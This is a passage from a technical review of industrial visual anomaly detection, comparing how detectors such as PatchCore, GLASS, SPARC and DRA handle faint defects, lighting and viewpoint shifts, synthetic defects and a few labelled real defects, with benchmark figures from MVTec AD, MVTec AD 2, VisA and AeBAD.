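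F1 is also a poor measure of whether a detector finds faint defects. It counts pixels, so large defects dominate, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend it because they believe it gives defects of all sizes equal weight. In the earlier example of one large stain and nine cracks, a detector that marked the stain and missed every crack would have an F1 of 96%. Some recent progress may come from marking large defects more fully. SuperADD, for example, fills in closed regions after thresholding the scores, which raises F1 on large defects without finding any new ones.

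SuperAD's F1 for whole images was 70.2% on the private set. In the public set, each product has 15 defective images and 4 to 12 good ones under each lighting condition, so a detector that flagged every image would have an F1 of at least 71%. If the private set has a similar mix, SuperAD did no better than flagging every image.

### What PatchCore's 39-point drop doesn't show

PatchCore's AU-PRO at a limit of 0.3 is 92.7% on MVTec AD and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. Fainter defects can explain only part of the gap, because the two datasets also differ in their products, types of defect, image shapes and general difficulty (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *SPARC*). MVTec AD 2 has transparent and overlapping items, more variable good products and defects at the edge of the image.

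Some of these differences measurably affect scores. Increasing only the image size, from 256 to 512 pixels, raised PatchCore's AU-PRO at the 0.05 limit on the private set from 28.8% to 41.9%. Mixed lighting lowered these scores to 26.0% and 35.8%, respectively. Other details of the set-up also matter. When Han and colleagues ran PatchCore on labelled test images with several lighting conditions, its AU-PRO at 0.3 was 42.8%, compared with the published 53.8%.

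INP-Former's image AUROC also fell, from 99.7% on MVTec AD to 63.4% on the public set of MVTec AD 2. It was 52.5% on cans and 46.1% on wall plugs, about as good as guessing. Changes in lighting explain little of the drop, since the average AUROC under regular lighting alone was 68.2%.

Liang and Osorio Rivera's image score probably made tiny defects harder to detect. They averaged the highest-scoring 1% of pixels in a 256 × 256 map, or 655 pixels. A piece of plastic that covers 0.1% of the image fills only about 66 pixels. Even if all 66 scored very high, they would be only a tenth of the pixels averaged, although smoothing the map spreads their influence somewhat. PatchCore avoids this dilution by taking the highest patch score.

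### The same products under a different light or from a different angle

Comparisons within one dataset give better evidence about normal shift. On the private sets of MVTec AD 2, mixed lighting reduced MSFlow's F1 from 21.8% to 9.0%, a relative drop of 59%. EfficientAD's F1 fell by 48%. The five ranked entries in the 2025 challenge fell by only 4% to 12%, which Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues attribute to the entries' extensive use of altered training images. PatchCore's F1 fell by only 8%, but it was just 3.7% before the lighting changed.

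SuperADD's average fell by about three points, and cans and wall plugs account for nearly four-fifths of that drop. Its score on cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%. Cans and wall plugs are also the two products whose defects Roming and colleagues describe as especially subtle, so changed lighting may well do the most harm where defects are faint. But cans are made of reflective metal, so a new lamp changes their appearance more than that of rice, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

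AeBAD, a 2023 dataset of aircraft-engine blades, tests changes of background, lighting and viewpoint separately. Its main part, AeBAD-S, has 521 training images and 1,639 test images. Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026) collected the image AUROCs below in *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*. Their own method builds on MMR, a detector that reconstructs features at several scales.

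| Detector | Same conditions as training | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
| Reverse distillation | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| MMR | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 |
| MiniMaxAD | 86.3 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Diaz-Bone and colleagues | 88.5 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

PatchCore's score fell 15 points under a new viewpoint but less than one point under new lighting. PatchCore averaged 71.0% on AeBAD-S, 28 points below its 99.1% on MVTec AD. About 24 points of that gap remain when the conditions match the training images, so again most of it isn't due to the change in conditions. Several detectors did better under new lighting than under the old, perhaps because the defects in that part of the test are easier.

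In another experiment, Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with textures and left the products and defects unchanged. PatchCore's average score dropped by 9.1 points and that of reverse distillation by 16.6, while U-Flow's dropped by only 1.8. The textures are much more intrusive than a normal change in a factory, but the new backgrounds clearly caused the drops. Masking out the background is fairly safe for faint defects, since it doesn't alter the product. It can't help when the lighting on the product itself changes, or when part of the product is missing.

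Researchers can also darken or shift existing test images by computer. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, did this with logical anomalies such as missing or extra parts. They left some test images unchanged and darkened or zoomed out others at random. The AUROCs of detectors that compare test images with normal ones fell by between 9.7 and 34.1 points. CSAD, one of the best, fell from 97.7% to 68.1%. Under both changes, many defect-free images received higher anomaly scores than the median unaltered anomaly, so no single threshold could have separated defect-free images from anomalies.

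Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting. They cite *RobustAD* (2025), a benchmark of real changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which warns that a detector robust to artificial changes may not be robust to real ones. *RobustAD* also warns that training on a benchmark's own artificial changes can leak its test conditions into the training data.

### When detection and localisation disagree

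It isn't always clear which of two detectors performs better when the lighting changes. INP-Former summarises each test image in a few vectors, called prototypes, and reconstructs the image's features from them. Because most of a defective product is still normal, the prototypes mainly describe the normal parts, so the defect should have a large reconstruction error. Liang and Osorio Rivera compared the standard version, which uses six prototypes, with a version that uses only one.

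Six prototypes did better than one on every measure on MVTec AD, but one prototype gave better localisation on the harder MVTec AD 2, with an AU-PRO of 34.0% against 28.5% on the private mixed set.

Under one of the added lighting changes in the public set, the six-prototype version had a higher image AUROC than the one-prototype version (66.5% against 64.6%) but a lower AU-PRO (23.5% against 30.2%). Compared with regular lighting, the six-prototype version lost 1.7 points of AUROC and 9.3 points of AU-PRO, while the one-prototype version lost 5.1 and 4.3. An engineer who only wants to sort pills would therefore choose the six-prototype version, while one who wants to see where the stain is would choose the one-prototype version.

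The difference in AUROC could easily be due to chance. With 15 defective and 12 good images, an AUROC near 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, and averaging over eight products reduces that only to three or four. The same scenes appear under each lighting condition, which cancels some of the error in a comparison, but Liang and Osorio Rivera trained each version only once. The advantage of one prototype in AU-PRO is more convincing because it appears on the public set and both private sets.

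Rankings on AeBAD-S also differ by metric. MiniMaxAD had a higher average image AUROC than PatchCore (87.0% compared with 71.0%) but a lower AU-PRO (79.4% compared with 87.8%).

### How ignoring the lamp can hide a stain

Making a detector less sensitive to lighting can also make it less sensitive to faint defects. In the pill factory, this could happen as follows:

1. A new lamp makes every pill look 10% darker. Patches on good pills move away from the features in the memory bank, and their anomaly scores rise.
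2. To stop the false alarms, the engineers make the detector accept a 10% darkening. They can add darkened training images to the memory bank, train a network to produce the same features for both versions, or remove the part of each feature that changes with brightness.
3. A faint stain also darkens the surface by 10%, but only in one place. A patch inside the stain, viewed on its own, looks like a patch on a good pill under the new lamp.
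4. The stained patch now gets a low score too.

Corrections are less likely to hide obvious defects than subtle ones. In the earlier model with 784 independent patches, the highest score on a good pill was typically about 3.1. If a correction halves every defect's effect, a crack that raised its patch's score by 10 still raises it by 5 and stands out, but a stain that raised it by 5 now raises it by only 2.5 and no longer stands out from the good patches.

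Correcting for the lamp's effect doesn't have to make a stain harder to detect. The correction is meant to lower the scores of good patches, and if it lowers the stain's score by less, the stain becomes easier to detect. The stain may also differ from the lamp's effect in colour or texture, and the patches around it stay bright. A method that uses such differences could ignore the lamp's effect and still find the stain.

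SuperADD takes the first route in step 2, multiplying the pixel values of its training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 before storing their features. It did better than SuperAD on average, but on the cans under regular lighting its F1 was 11.6%, compared with 17.3% for SuperAD. This lower score could be explained if tolerating changes in lighting makes faint defects harder to find. But SuperADD also uses a different network, memory bank and threshold, so the brightness scaling may not be the cause.

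### GNL: the same features for altered copies

*Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) takes the second approach with generalized normality learning (GNL), which builds on reverse distillation. During training, GNL alters the appearance of each good image and penalises the network if its compressed features or final reconstruction differ between the original and the altered copies. It leaves out alterations such as shearing and shifting because these might create something that counts as a defect.

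GNL also adjusts each test image. It sorts the values in the early layers of the network and does the same for a randomly chosen good training image. It then replaces each test value $C_{(i)}$ of rank $i$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,C_{(i)}+\alpha V_{(i)},$$

where $V_{(i)}$ is the training image's value of the same rank and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If a new lamp has raised all the values, this moves them back towards their usual range. The order of the values stays the same, so the brightest spot remains the brightest.

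The same adjustment could also weaken the signal from a stain. Suppose the stain produces the highest value in the test image, 10, and the highest value in the training image is 6. With $\alpha=0.5$, the stain's value falls to 8, halving its excess over the training maximum. An obvious defect is more likely than a faint one to remain detectable after this reduction.

Cao, Zhu and Pang report that GNL beat earlier methods by more than 10% in AUROC on shifted images and kept its accuracy on unshifted ones. Only one of their four datasets, MVTec AD, has factory defects. The other three use different object classes or digits as anomalies, for example by counting anything that isn't an elephant as anomalous. The results are therefore good evidence that GNL tolerates new image styles, but weak evidence that it can still detect a faint stain when the style changes.

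### ShiftSplit-AD: widespread changes and local ones

A new lamp affects the whole pill, while a stain affects a few patches. Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, tries to use this difference without any images from the new conditions. The method divides each test image into 256 patches and subtracts from each patch feature its nearest neighbour in the memory bank. The differences form a matrix $R$ with one row per patch, which the method splits into two parts, $L$ and $S$, by minimising

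$$\tfrac12\lVert R-L-S\rVert_F^2+\lambda_L\lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda_S\sum_i\lVert S_i\rVert_2.$$

The first term keeps $L+S$ close to $R$. The second, the sum of $L$'s singular values, favours an $L$ whose changes lie in a few directions and are shared by many patches. The third favours an $S$ in which most rows are zero, so that only a few patches stand out. The image's score is the average size of the five largest rows of $S$. Ideally, $L$ would capture the lamp's effect, leaving the stain in $S$.

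On AeBAD-S, this raised the image AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%, but the effect depended on the type of defect:

| Defect | AUROC before the split | AUROC with $S$ only |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| Fracture | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Groove | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Breakdown | 88.9 | 78.0 |

Detection improved for the three hardest types and got worse only for the easiest. So suppressing a shift doesn't always make the hardest defects harder to find. When the shift has raised the scores of good images, removing it may improve detection of these defects the most.

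The split made results worse when there was no shift. On four MVTec AD products that Muhamath hadn't used to choose the settings, average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.3%. On bottles, pixel average precision, which measures how well the method outlines defects, fell from 73.6% to 39.5%.

Muhamath's measurements on bottles show why. Capturing 90% of the difference matrix took an average of 43 directions for defective images and 48 for good images with added noise. The idea assumes that defects take many directions to describe and shifts only a few, but these defects were at least as concentrated as the artificial shift, so $L$ absorbed part of them too. Spatial extent doesn't reliably separate defects from shifts either, since a worn surface can cover half a product and a reflection can be as small as a scratch.

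### SPARC: learning the shift from eight good products

SPARC uses up to eight images of good products taken under the new conditions. If the factory can check eight pills by hand after it changes the lamp, the correction works like this:

1. At each position in the image, collect the patch features of the eight pills and compute their mean $\mu$.
2. Find the directions in which the eight features differ from $\mu$. There are at most seven, because the differences add up to zero. Put them in the columns of a matrix $V$.
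3. Replace the feature $f$ at that position in every test image with $f-VV^T(f-\mu)$, which removes any deviation along those seven directions.
4. Apply the same correction to the stored training features, so that the comparison is fair.

If a defect's direction were random, removing seven directions from features of 384 numbers would reduce its squared size by less than 2% on average. Han and colleagues caution that real defects needn't point in random directions, and a faint stain that resembles a change in brightness is an obvious exception.

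The correction also does not remove any change that all eight pills share, because that change becomes part of $\mu$. It therefore suits lighting that varies between photographs, as in the test images of MVTec AD 2, but it would remove little of the effect of a new lamp that changed every photograph in the same way.

The table shows results with eight calibration images. AnomalyDINO is similar to PatchCore but uses DINOv2 features, and SubspaceAD applies PCA to such features.

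| Detector | Image AUROC, MVTec AD 2 | AU-PRO at 0.05, MVTec AD 2 | Image AUROC, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7 → 83.6 | 19.0 → 20.4 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7 → 82.0 | 37.0 → 38.8 | 95.3 → 93.7 |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9 → 85.8 | 35.4 → 45.6 | 98.1 → 98.2 |

Image AUROC rises substantially on MVTec AD 2, but defect localisation hardly improves for PatchCore and AnomalyDINO. Results on VisA, which has no deliberate shift, change little.

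The gains in AUROC probably overstate what a factory would see. Han and colleagues picked the eight calibration images at random from the good test images and evaluated on the rest. MVTec AD 2 shows the same items under several lighting conditions, so many of the remaining good images show an item that was already among the eight. Eight random images cover about half of the scenes for the cans (12 good scenes under six conditions) and about 90% for the fruit jelly (five scenes under four conditions). SPARC can then lower the scores of these items by removing their individual peculiarities as well as the effect of the lighting. When Han and colleagues removed every image of the calibration scenes from the test, the gains in detection were smaller, though still positive for most detectors, and the results for localisation were mixed.

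A simpler method, given the same eight images as SPARC, adjusts the network's internal averages to a mixture of old and new images. On three detectors, including PatchCore, it raised AU-PRO at 0.05 on MVTec AD 2 by 6.1 points, compared with 2.7 for SPARC. But SPARC raised image AUROC by 12.9 points on MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S together, compared with 1.5 for the simpler method. The simpler method might be the better choice for a faint stain that an inspector has to locate.

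Faint defects can also spoil the calibration. If an inspector overlooks a stain on one of the eight pills, SPARC treats the stain's direction as harmless variation at that position and removes that direction from every later image. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the eight good images with defective ones. The average gain in image AUROC remained positive with up to three defective images, but localisation deteriorated sooner.

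## Training on artificial defects and on a few real ones

All the corrections for changed lighting start from a detector trained only on good products. Such a detector has no guarantee unless engineers assume something about where defects lie. Training a classifier on artificial defects is one way to make that assumption.

Let $p$ be the density of normal examples and $q$ the density of artificial defects. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of both and has unlimited data, its best estimate of the probability that an example $x$ is artificial is

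$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

An artificial defect just outside the normal range raises $q$ there, so the score starts to rise close to the normal data and the boundary tightens. Obvious artificial defects don't have this effect. If they are all bright blue blotches, for example, $q$ is practically zero around a pill with a faint scratch. If an occasional good pill has a similar mark, $p$ is small but positive and the ideal score is zero, the same as for a perfect pill. If no good pill has one, the formula becomes 0/0, and the score depends on how the network extrapolates. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this, because the scratched pill may score no higher than the good ones.

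Artificial defects can also be too faint. If they have the same distribution as good products, $q$ equals $p$ and the score is 0.5 everywhere. Useful ones lie somewhere in between and differ from normal in the right way, since training on faint stains probably does little to help a classifier detect missing print.

### Defects made in the image

The most obvious way to make an artificial defect is to edit the photograph itself. CutPaste cuts a rectangle out of a defect-free image, rotates it or changes its colours, and pastes it back at a random position. NSA takes blocks of different sizes from various images and blends them in with Poisson editing, which hides the seams. DRAEM draws irregular blotches with Perlin noise, a method for generating random cloud-like shapes, and fills them with textures from an unrelated image collection.

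These defects vary in shape and texture, but most of them are easy to see. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, make fainter ones for their detector GLASS by letting the product show through. Inside the blotch, each new pixel is

$$x'=\beta x+(1-\beta)t,$$

where $x$ is the original pixel, $t$ is the pixel of the added texture and $\beta$ is a random number between 0.2 and 0.8, usually near 0.5. If the texture is 100 grey levels darker than the pill, a $\beta$ of 0.8 produces a blotch only 20 levels darker. GLASS also varies the outline, using a single blotch, the overlap of two or both together.

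Chen and colleagues tested this overlay by replacing it with the older recipes and leaving the rest of GLASS unchanged. On MVTec AD, CutPaste lowered the image AUROC by 0.5 points and NSA by 0.2, and each lowered AU-PRO by 3.2 points. Fixing $\beta$ at 0.5 left the image AUROC at 99.7% and lowered AU-PRO by half a point. The benefit of varying the contrast may be larger on fainter defects, but MVTec AD is too easy to show it.

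Lowering the contrast of an artificial blotch does not by itself make it look like a real defect. In *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, a review of how well simulated data prepare inspection systems for real factories, Tao and Choi (2026) warn that synthetic defects may not match the physical processes behind scratches, dents, contamination and missing parts. A dent, for example, changes how the surface reflects light, so it may have a bright side and a dark side, which a semi-transparent texture would have only by chance.

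### Defects made in feature space

SimpleNet adds random noise to patch features. This noise is fast to generate and can be made as faint as needed, but its direction is random. In a feature of 1,536 numbers, on average only 1/1,536 of the noise's squared length lies along any given direction, so the noise will seldom look much like a particular defect.

GLASS starts with the same kind of noise and then uses the classifier itself to decide where the artificial anomaly should go:

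1. Take the feature $u$ of a patch from a good image and add a little Gaussian noise to get $g$.
2. Compute the loss $L(g)$, which is high when the current classifier scores $g$ as normal even though its label is "anomalous".
3. Move $g$ by a fixed distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which leads towards features that the classifier still accepts:
$$\tilde g=g+\eta\,\frac{\nabla L(g)}{\lVert\nabla L(g)\rVert}.$$
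4. After every few moves, check the distance between $\tilde g$ and $u$. If it is less than $r_1$, push $\tilde g$ out to $r_1$. If it is more than $r_2$, pull it back to $r_2$. The usual settings are $r_1=1$ and $r_2=2$.
5. Train the classifier to reject the result and accept $u$, then repeat with new noise.

As the classifier improves, the artificial anomalies move to wherever it still makes mistakes. Step 4 keeps them from drifting too far from $u$ or collapsing back onto it.

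The distance check covers only the feature that the anomaly started from. Step 3 moves the anomaly towards features that look normal, so it may end up right next to the feature of another good patch. The classifier is then trained to reject something normal. A second version of GLASS measures distances from the centre of all the normal features instead. Its anomalies overlap with normal features by design, because about a quarter of the normal features lie outside the inner limit. Rare but acceptable products are the most likely to be wrongly rejected as a result.

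To test GLASS on faint real defects, Chen and colleagues had five people each pick faint examples from all 15 products of MVTec AD. The table shows image AUROCs for versions of GLASS trained on different artificial defects.

| Artificial defects used in training | All of MVTec AD | Faint real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Image overlays only | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| Feature noise only | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Overlays and noise | 99.5 | 98.7 |
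| Overlays, noise and gradient steps | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| All of these, with distance limits | 99.7 | 99.6 |

The improvements are larger on the faint defects, as Chen and colleagues hoped, but the test is tiny. Each person chose six defective and two good images per product, which gives 12 pairs of one defective and one good image per person and product, and 900 pairs in all. GLASS's AUROC of 99.6% means it ranked about four pairs wrongly, compared with about 12 without the gradient steps and distance limits. SimpleNet, at 99.3%, ranked about six wrongly. A lead of two pairs in 900 is very little evidence that GLASS is better than SimpleNet, especially since different people may have picked the same images.

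The test also shows that defects that look faint to people may not be hard for detectors. PatchCore's AUROC was 97.6% on the faint selection and 99.1% on the whole dataset.

Results on VisA are more persuasive. On its capsule images, PatchCore had an AUROC of 76.8%, SimpleNet 92.4% and GLASS 96.8%. On one of its two macaroni products, the figures were 76.0%, 80.8% and 96.2%. These are real defects that none of the detectors had trained on, and the gaps are far too large to come from a few pairs. But the results don't show which part of GLASS produced the improvement, because Chen and colleagues ran their main ablation only on MVTec AD and test sets derived from it.

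Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Chen and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 97.1% for SimpleNet on VisA, while Sträter and colleagues report 87.9%. Differences in set-up can evidently change a score by more than most of the improvements these papers claim.

Sträter and colleagues' own detector, GeneralAD, also adds noise to features, but its classifier processes all the patches of an image together, while SimpleNet scores each patch separately. GeneralAD can therefore distort only some patches, as a real defect would, or shuffle patches to imitate parts in the wrong place. Adding shuffling to noise raised AUROC from 83.8% to 84.9% on MVTec LOCO, an inspection dataset that includes logical anomalies, but lowered it from 94.3% to 74.5% on aircraft models.

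The pretrained network matters at least as much. GeneralAD's AUROC on MVTec AD was 83.8% with an older vision transformer and 99.2% with a DINOv2 network of similar size. On MVTec LOCO, GeneralAD with this DINOv2 network beat SimpleNet by 7.1 points. Giving SimpleNet the same network removed 4.1 of those points, so the distortions and the joint classifier account for at most about three.

### Defects made by a generator

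Mirzae and colleagues generate whole images that are almost, but not quite, normal. They use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. During training, the model receives good images with varying amounts of added noise and learns in which direction to change each one to make it more probable. This direction is $s_\theta(x,t)\approx\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the density of images at noise level $t$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps

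$$dx=-g(t)^2s_\theta(x,t)\,dt+g(t)\,d\hat w,$$

with $t$ running backwards, so that each step moves towards more probable images. The function $g$ sets the size of the steps, and $d\hat w$ is a little fresh noise.

The full method is as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model on the normal images and stop before it has learned to reproduce them well.
2. Take a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, freeze its first six layers and train the rest, with a small classifier on top, to separate normal images from generated ones.
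3. Discard the classifier and store the features $m$ of all the normal training images.
4. Score a test image by adding up the squared distances from its feature $f$ to the $k$ nearest stored features, $\sum_{n=1}^{k}\lVert f-m_n\rVert^2$. Changing $k$ from 1 to 50 made almost no difference.

The generated images therefore affect the score only by changing the features. This is probably safer than using the classifier's output directly, because an anomaly unlike any of the generated images can still be far from every stored feature.

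The difficult decision is when to stop the training in step 1. Mirzae and colleagues use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. It works by passing both sets through a pretrained network called Inception and comparing the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

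where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. With a single feature, this is just the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. FID describes sets, however, not individual images. A batch with a moderate FID could consist of images that are all slightly wrong, or of perfect images mixed with terrible ones, and only the first kind is what the method needs.

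As a rule of thumb, Mirzae and colleagues stop training when the model's FID is about five times what it reaches when fully trained. For a single CIFAR-10 class, that means an FID of about 40 instead of 8. They also tried other stopping points. The table gives AUROCs for the standard CIFAR-10 test and for CIFAR-10vs100, where the anomalies come from the CIFAR-100 class on which the detector does worst.

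| FID at the stopping point | Other CIFAR-10 classes | CIFAR-10vs100 |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 91.0 | 65.5 |
| Above 300 | 96.8 | 82.7 |
| 100 to 200 | 97.7 | 87.1 |
| 30 to 50 | 99.1 | 90.0 |
| Below 20 | 92.6 | 68.2 |

Generated images with an FID below 20 are almost normal, and training on them is barely better than using none. The formula for the ideal classifier predicts this when $q$ is close to $p$.

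The crude images at the other end of the table, with an FID above 300, still produced about 70% of the total gain on the near anomalies. The near-normal images added another seven points. So obvious counterexamples can teach a network quite a lot about subtle differences, at least between object classes. This may be because training on cats against almost anything makes the features capture more of what cats have in common.

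The stopping point matters more than Mirzae and colleagues suggest. They describe the method as robust, with at most 2% variation for reasonable FIDs, but stopping at an FID below 20 instead of 30–50 lowers performance on CIFAR-10vs100 by nearly 22 points. Stopping too early does much less harm than stopping too late. A factory can calculate the FID from good pills alone, but it needs examples of its own defects to check whether an FID of 40 or 100 suits them.

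In the earlier comparison on MVTec AD, the method fell well short of PatchCore on real factory defects. The generated images raised its AUROC from 82.5% to 86.4%, but they contain mistakes all over the picture. The method also describes each test image with a single vector, on which a small scratch has little effect. A generator that altered only a small part of an image of a good product, combined with patch features, would suit the problem better.

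### Do the classifiers learn defects or editing traces?

All of these methods can leave traces. A pasted rectangle has edges, an overlay changes the fine grain of the image, and a half-trained generator produces textures that don't occur in real photographs. A classifier can lower its training error by detecting those traces without learning anything useful about cracks. Mirzae and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to avoid generators with noisy output.

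Mirzae and colleagues repeated the MVTec AD experiment with images from six other generators, including several GANs. All six made detection worse than using no generated images, with AUROCs from 68.8% to 80.5%. Editing traces could explain this, but so could a lack of variety in the images, which they also mention.

One way to check is to test on anomalies that come from a different process than the training anomalies. Mirzae and colleagues' method kept its lead when tested on real CIFAR-100 classes. GLASS allows a more revealing comparison, because Chen and colleagues also built a test set of faint artificial defects by using their own overlay formula with pieces of other good images as the texture. On this set, GLASS had an AUROC of 94.4% when trained only on overlays and 84.1% when trained only on feature noise. On the faint real defects, training on noise did better, with 98.4% against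 97.4% for overlays. The ten-point advantage of training on overlays therefore appeared only when the test defects were also overlays.

The artificial set is a poor way to compare GLASS with other detectors, because GLASS was trained on the same kind of defect. When $\beta$ was 0.7, the faintest level, GLASS had an AUROC of 88.0%, compared with 80.7% for PatchCore and 68.5% for SimpleNet, neither of which was trained on such defects. The set is still useful for seeing how one detector's performance changes with contrast. PatchCore's AUROC, for instance, fell from 97.9% to 80.7% as $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

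Another check is to add harmless changes that resemble the artificial anomalies. Chen and colleagues altered the background colours in VisA's capsule images and added noise to the background, but left the capsules unchanged. SimpleNet's AUROC dropped by 6.2 points and GLASS's by 0.7. SimpleNet trains on noisy features, so it may have learned to treat noise in general as a defect, although image noise differs from feature noise.

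A sham defect would be a more direct test. An engineer could cut a piece out of a good image and paste it back in the same place, using the same blending and compression as for the artificial defects. The product hasn't changed, so if the detector gives these images higher scores than untouched ones, it is responding to the editing.

### Adding a few real defects

Real defects don't have editing traces, and most factories have at least a few examples. In open-set supervised detection, the detector trains on many good images and a handful of defective ones, then has to find both known and new types of defect.

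DevNet does this by setting targets for the anomaly score. It expresses each score as $z$, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a reference bell curve, and minimises

$$(1-y)\,|z|+y\max(0,\,5-z),$$

where $y$ is 0 for a good image and 1 for a defective one. Good images should therefore score near 0 and defective ones at least 5. The image score is an average over the highest-scoring 10% of patches, which dilutes any defect smaller than that. Nothing in the formula determines how a new type of defect will score.

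*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) adds three components to this approach in its detector, DRA. The first learns from artificial defects, mostly made by pasting a recoloured rectangle into a good image. The second subtracts the average features of five good reference images from those of the input image and looks for anomalies in what remains. The third learns what good images have in common, and DRA subtracts its score from the sum of the other components' scores.

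*SaliencyCut* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2023) chooses what to paste by calculating how strongly each pixel of a good image affects the network's loss. It takes the parts with little influence, on the theory that they are the least typical of a good product, and pastes them into another good image at the same position. With well-aligned pills under one lamp, though, the result could be another good pill with faint seams. Choosing parts this way instead of using random rectangles raised the average AUROC on carpets and metal nuts by only 0.9 points.

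In their hardest test, Ding and colleagues train on known defects of a single type and test only on the other types. The table compares AUROCs after training on one known defect and on ten. KDAD is a teacher-student detector that trains on good images only.

| Dataset | KDAD | DevNet | DRA | SaliencyCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpets | 77.9 | 76.7 / 84.7 | 90.1 / 93.5 | 96.0 / 96.5 |
| Metal nuts | 73.4 | 85.5 / 96.5 | 93.2 / 94.5 | 96.1 / 97.7 |
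| Fabrics (AITEX) | 58.0 | 64.6 / 68.3 | 68.4 / 73.3 | 72.7 / 80.6 |
| Solar cells (ELPV) | 73.7 | 64.8 / 70.2 | 70.3 / 76.6 | 72.7 / 78.1 |
| Mars rover photographs | 64.4 | 51.1 / 58.8 | 66.7 / 69.5 | 67.0 / 70.3 |

Training on known defects often helps detectors find unknown types, but not always. DevNet did worse than KDAD on solar cells and Mars photographs even with ten examples. With one example, all three detectors did worse than KDAD on solar cells. The benefit depends a lot on which type is used for training. On fabrics, DevNet's AUROC on the other types was 81.0% after training on neps (small knots of fibre), but only 58.5% after training on broken picks (breaks in the crosswise threads). KDAD scored 56.6% and 70.5% on the same two tests.

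KDAD is also a weak baseline. Its average AUROC on MVTec AD was 86.1%, compared with 99.1% for PatchCore. Chen and colleagues measured 100% for PatchCore on metal nuts, so it must do about as well on every type of metal-nut defect. The best result for metal nuts in the table, after training on ten real defects, is 97.7%. These experiments therefore show that open-set training can improve on an old normal-only detector, but they don't show that it beats a good one.

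Training on real defects may even have slightly hurt SaliencyCut's performance on carpets. Its AUROC was 98.4% with no real defects in training and 97.1% with ten drawn from all the defect types. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and real defects helped on the other four textures that Ye, Hu and colleagues tested both ways.

Artificial defects don't reliably prevent a bias towards the known types either. In Ding and colleagues' test, adding them to the known defects raised AUROC on carpets from 78.8% to 82.4%. On endoscopy images it lowered AUROC from 80.6% to 73.0%, perhaps because the artificial anomalies, which came from another medical dataset, looked too different from the real lesions. The complete version of DRA reached 84.4% on the endoscopy images.

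DevNet and KDAD use different networks, so the known defects may not be the only reason for the gaps between their results. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) make a cleaner comparison between normal-only detectors and versions of the same detectors also trained on labelled anomalies. They set both thresholds to the same false-alarm rate and define relative scoring bias as the difference between the shares of anomalies that the two versions detect. Across different kinds of test anomaly, the extra training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

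For example, suppose a detector trained only on good pills gives them scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while stains and cracks both have a mean score of 2 and the same spread. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 and the detector finds 64% of each defect type. The factory then trains it on known stains. Its features shift towards colour, so stains now average 5 and cracks only 1. The detector finds nearly every stain but only 26% of the cracks. If the test set consists mostly of stains, the new detector looks much better.

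*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) illustrates the same bias with coloured digits. After training a classifier on blue anomalies, the researchers altered various anomalies so that the classifier would accept them as normal. An altered blue digit looked roughly like a normal one, but altered cyan and yellow digits didn't, which suggests that the classifier had learned to detect blue rather than to recognise normal digits.

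A factory that knows several types of defect can look for this bias by leaving one type out of training and measuring how many defects of that type the detector still finds. The test needs a fair number of these defects. With only 20 cracks, for example, a detection rate of 64% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the factory would notice a drop to 26% but could easily miss a drop to 50%.

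## Changing the features and the stored examples of normality

Most of the stronger detectors build on a pretrained network that stays wholly or mostly frozen, whether or not they train on defects. Their own training therefore can't recover information that the network has discarded. If the network gives a cracked patch and an intact one the same feature, no memory bank, classifier or threshold can separate them later.

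Many recent detectors take their features from DINOv2 or DINOv3 instead of PatchCore's original ImageNet network. A DINOv2 network divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a feature for each patch. It then revises the features in a series of layers, and in every layer each patch takes in information from all the others. The medium-sized version has 12 layers, the large one has 24 and the largest has 40.

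### What the layers keep and lose

In *FATE*, Wang (2026) measured how strongly each layer of the large DINOv2 reacts to defects. At each layer, Wang compared how far the features of defective and normal patches were from the average feature at the same position in good images. The difference in distance was large in the middle layers and shrank over the last three. The features also became less varied. On cables, they effectively used about 34 directions at layer 14 but only 11 at the last layer. This is probably because late layers summarise what an object is, which a defect such as a crack in a pill doesn't change.

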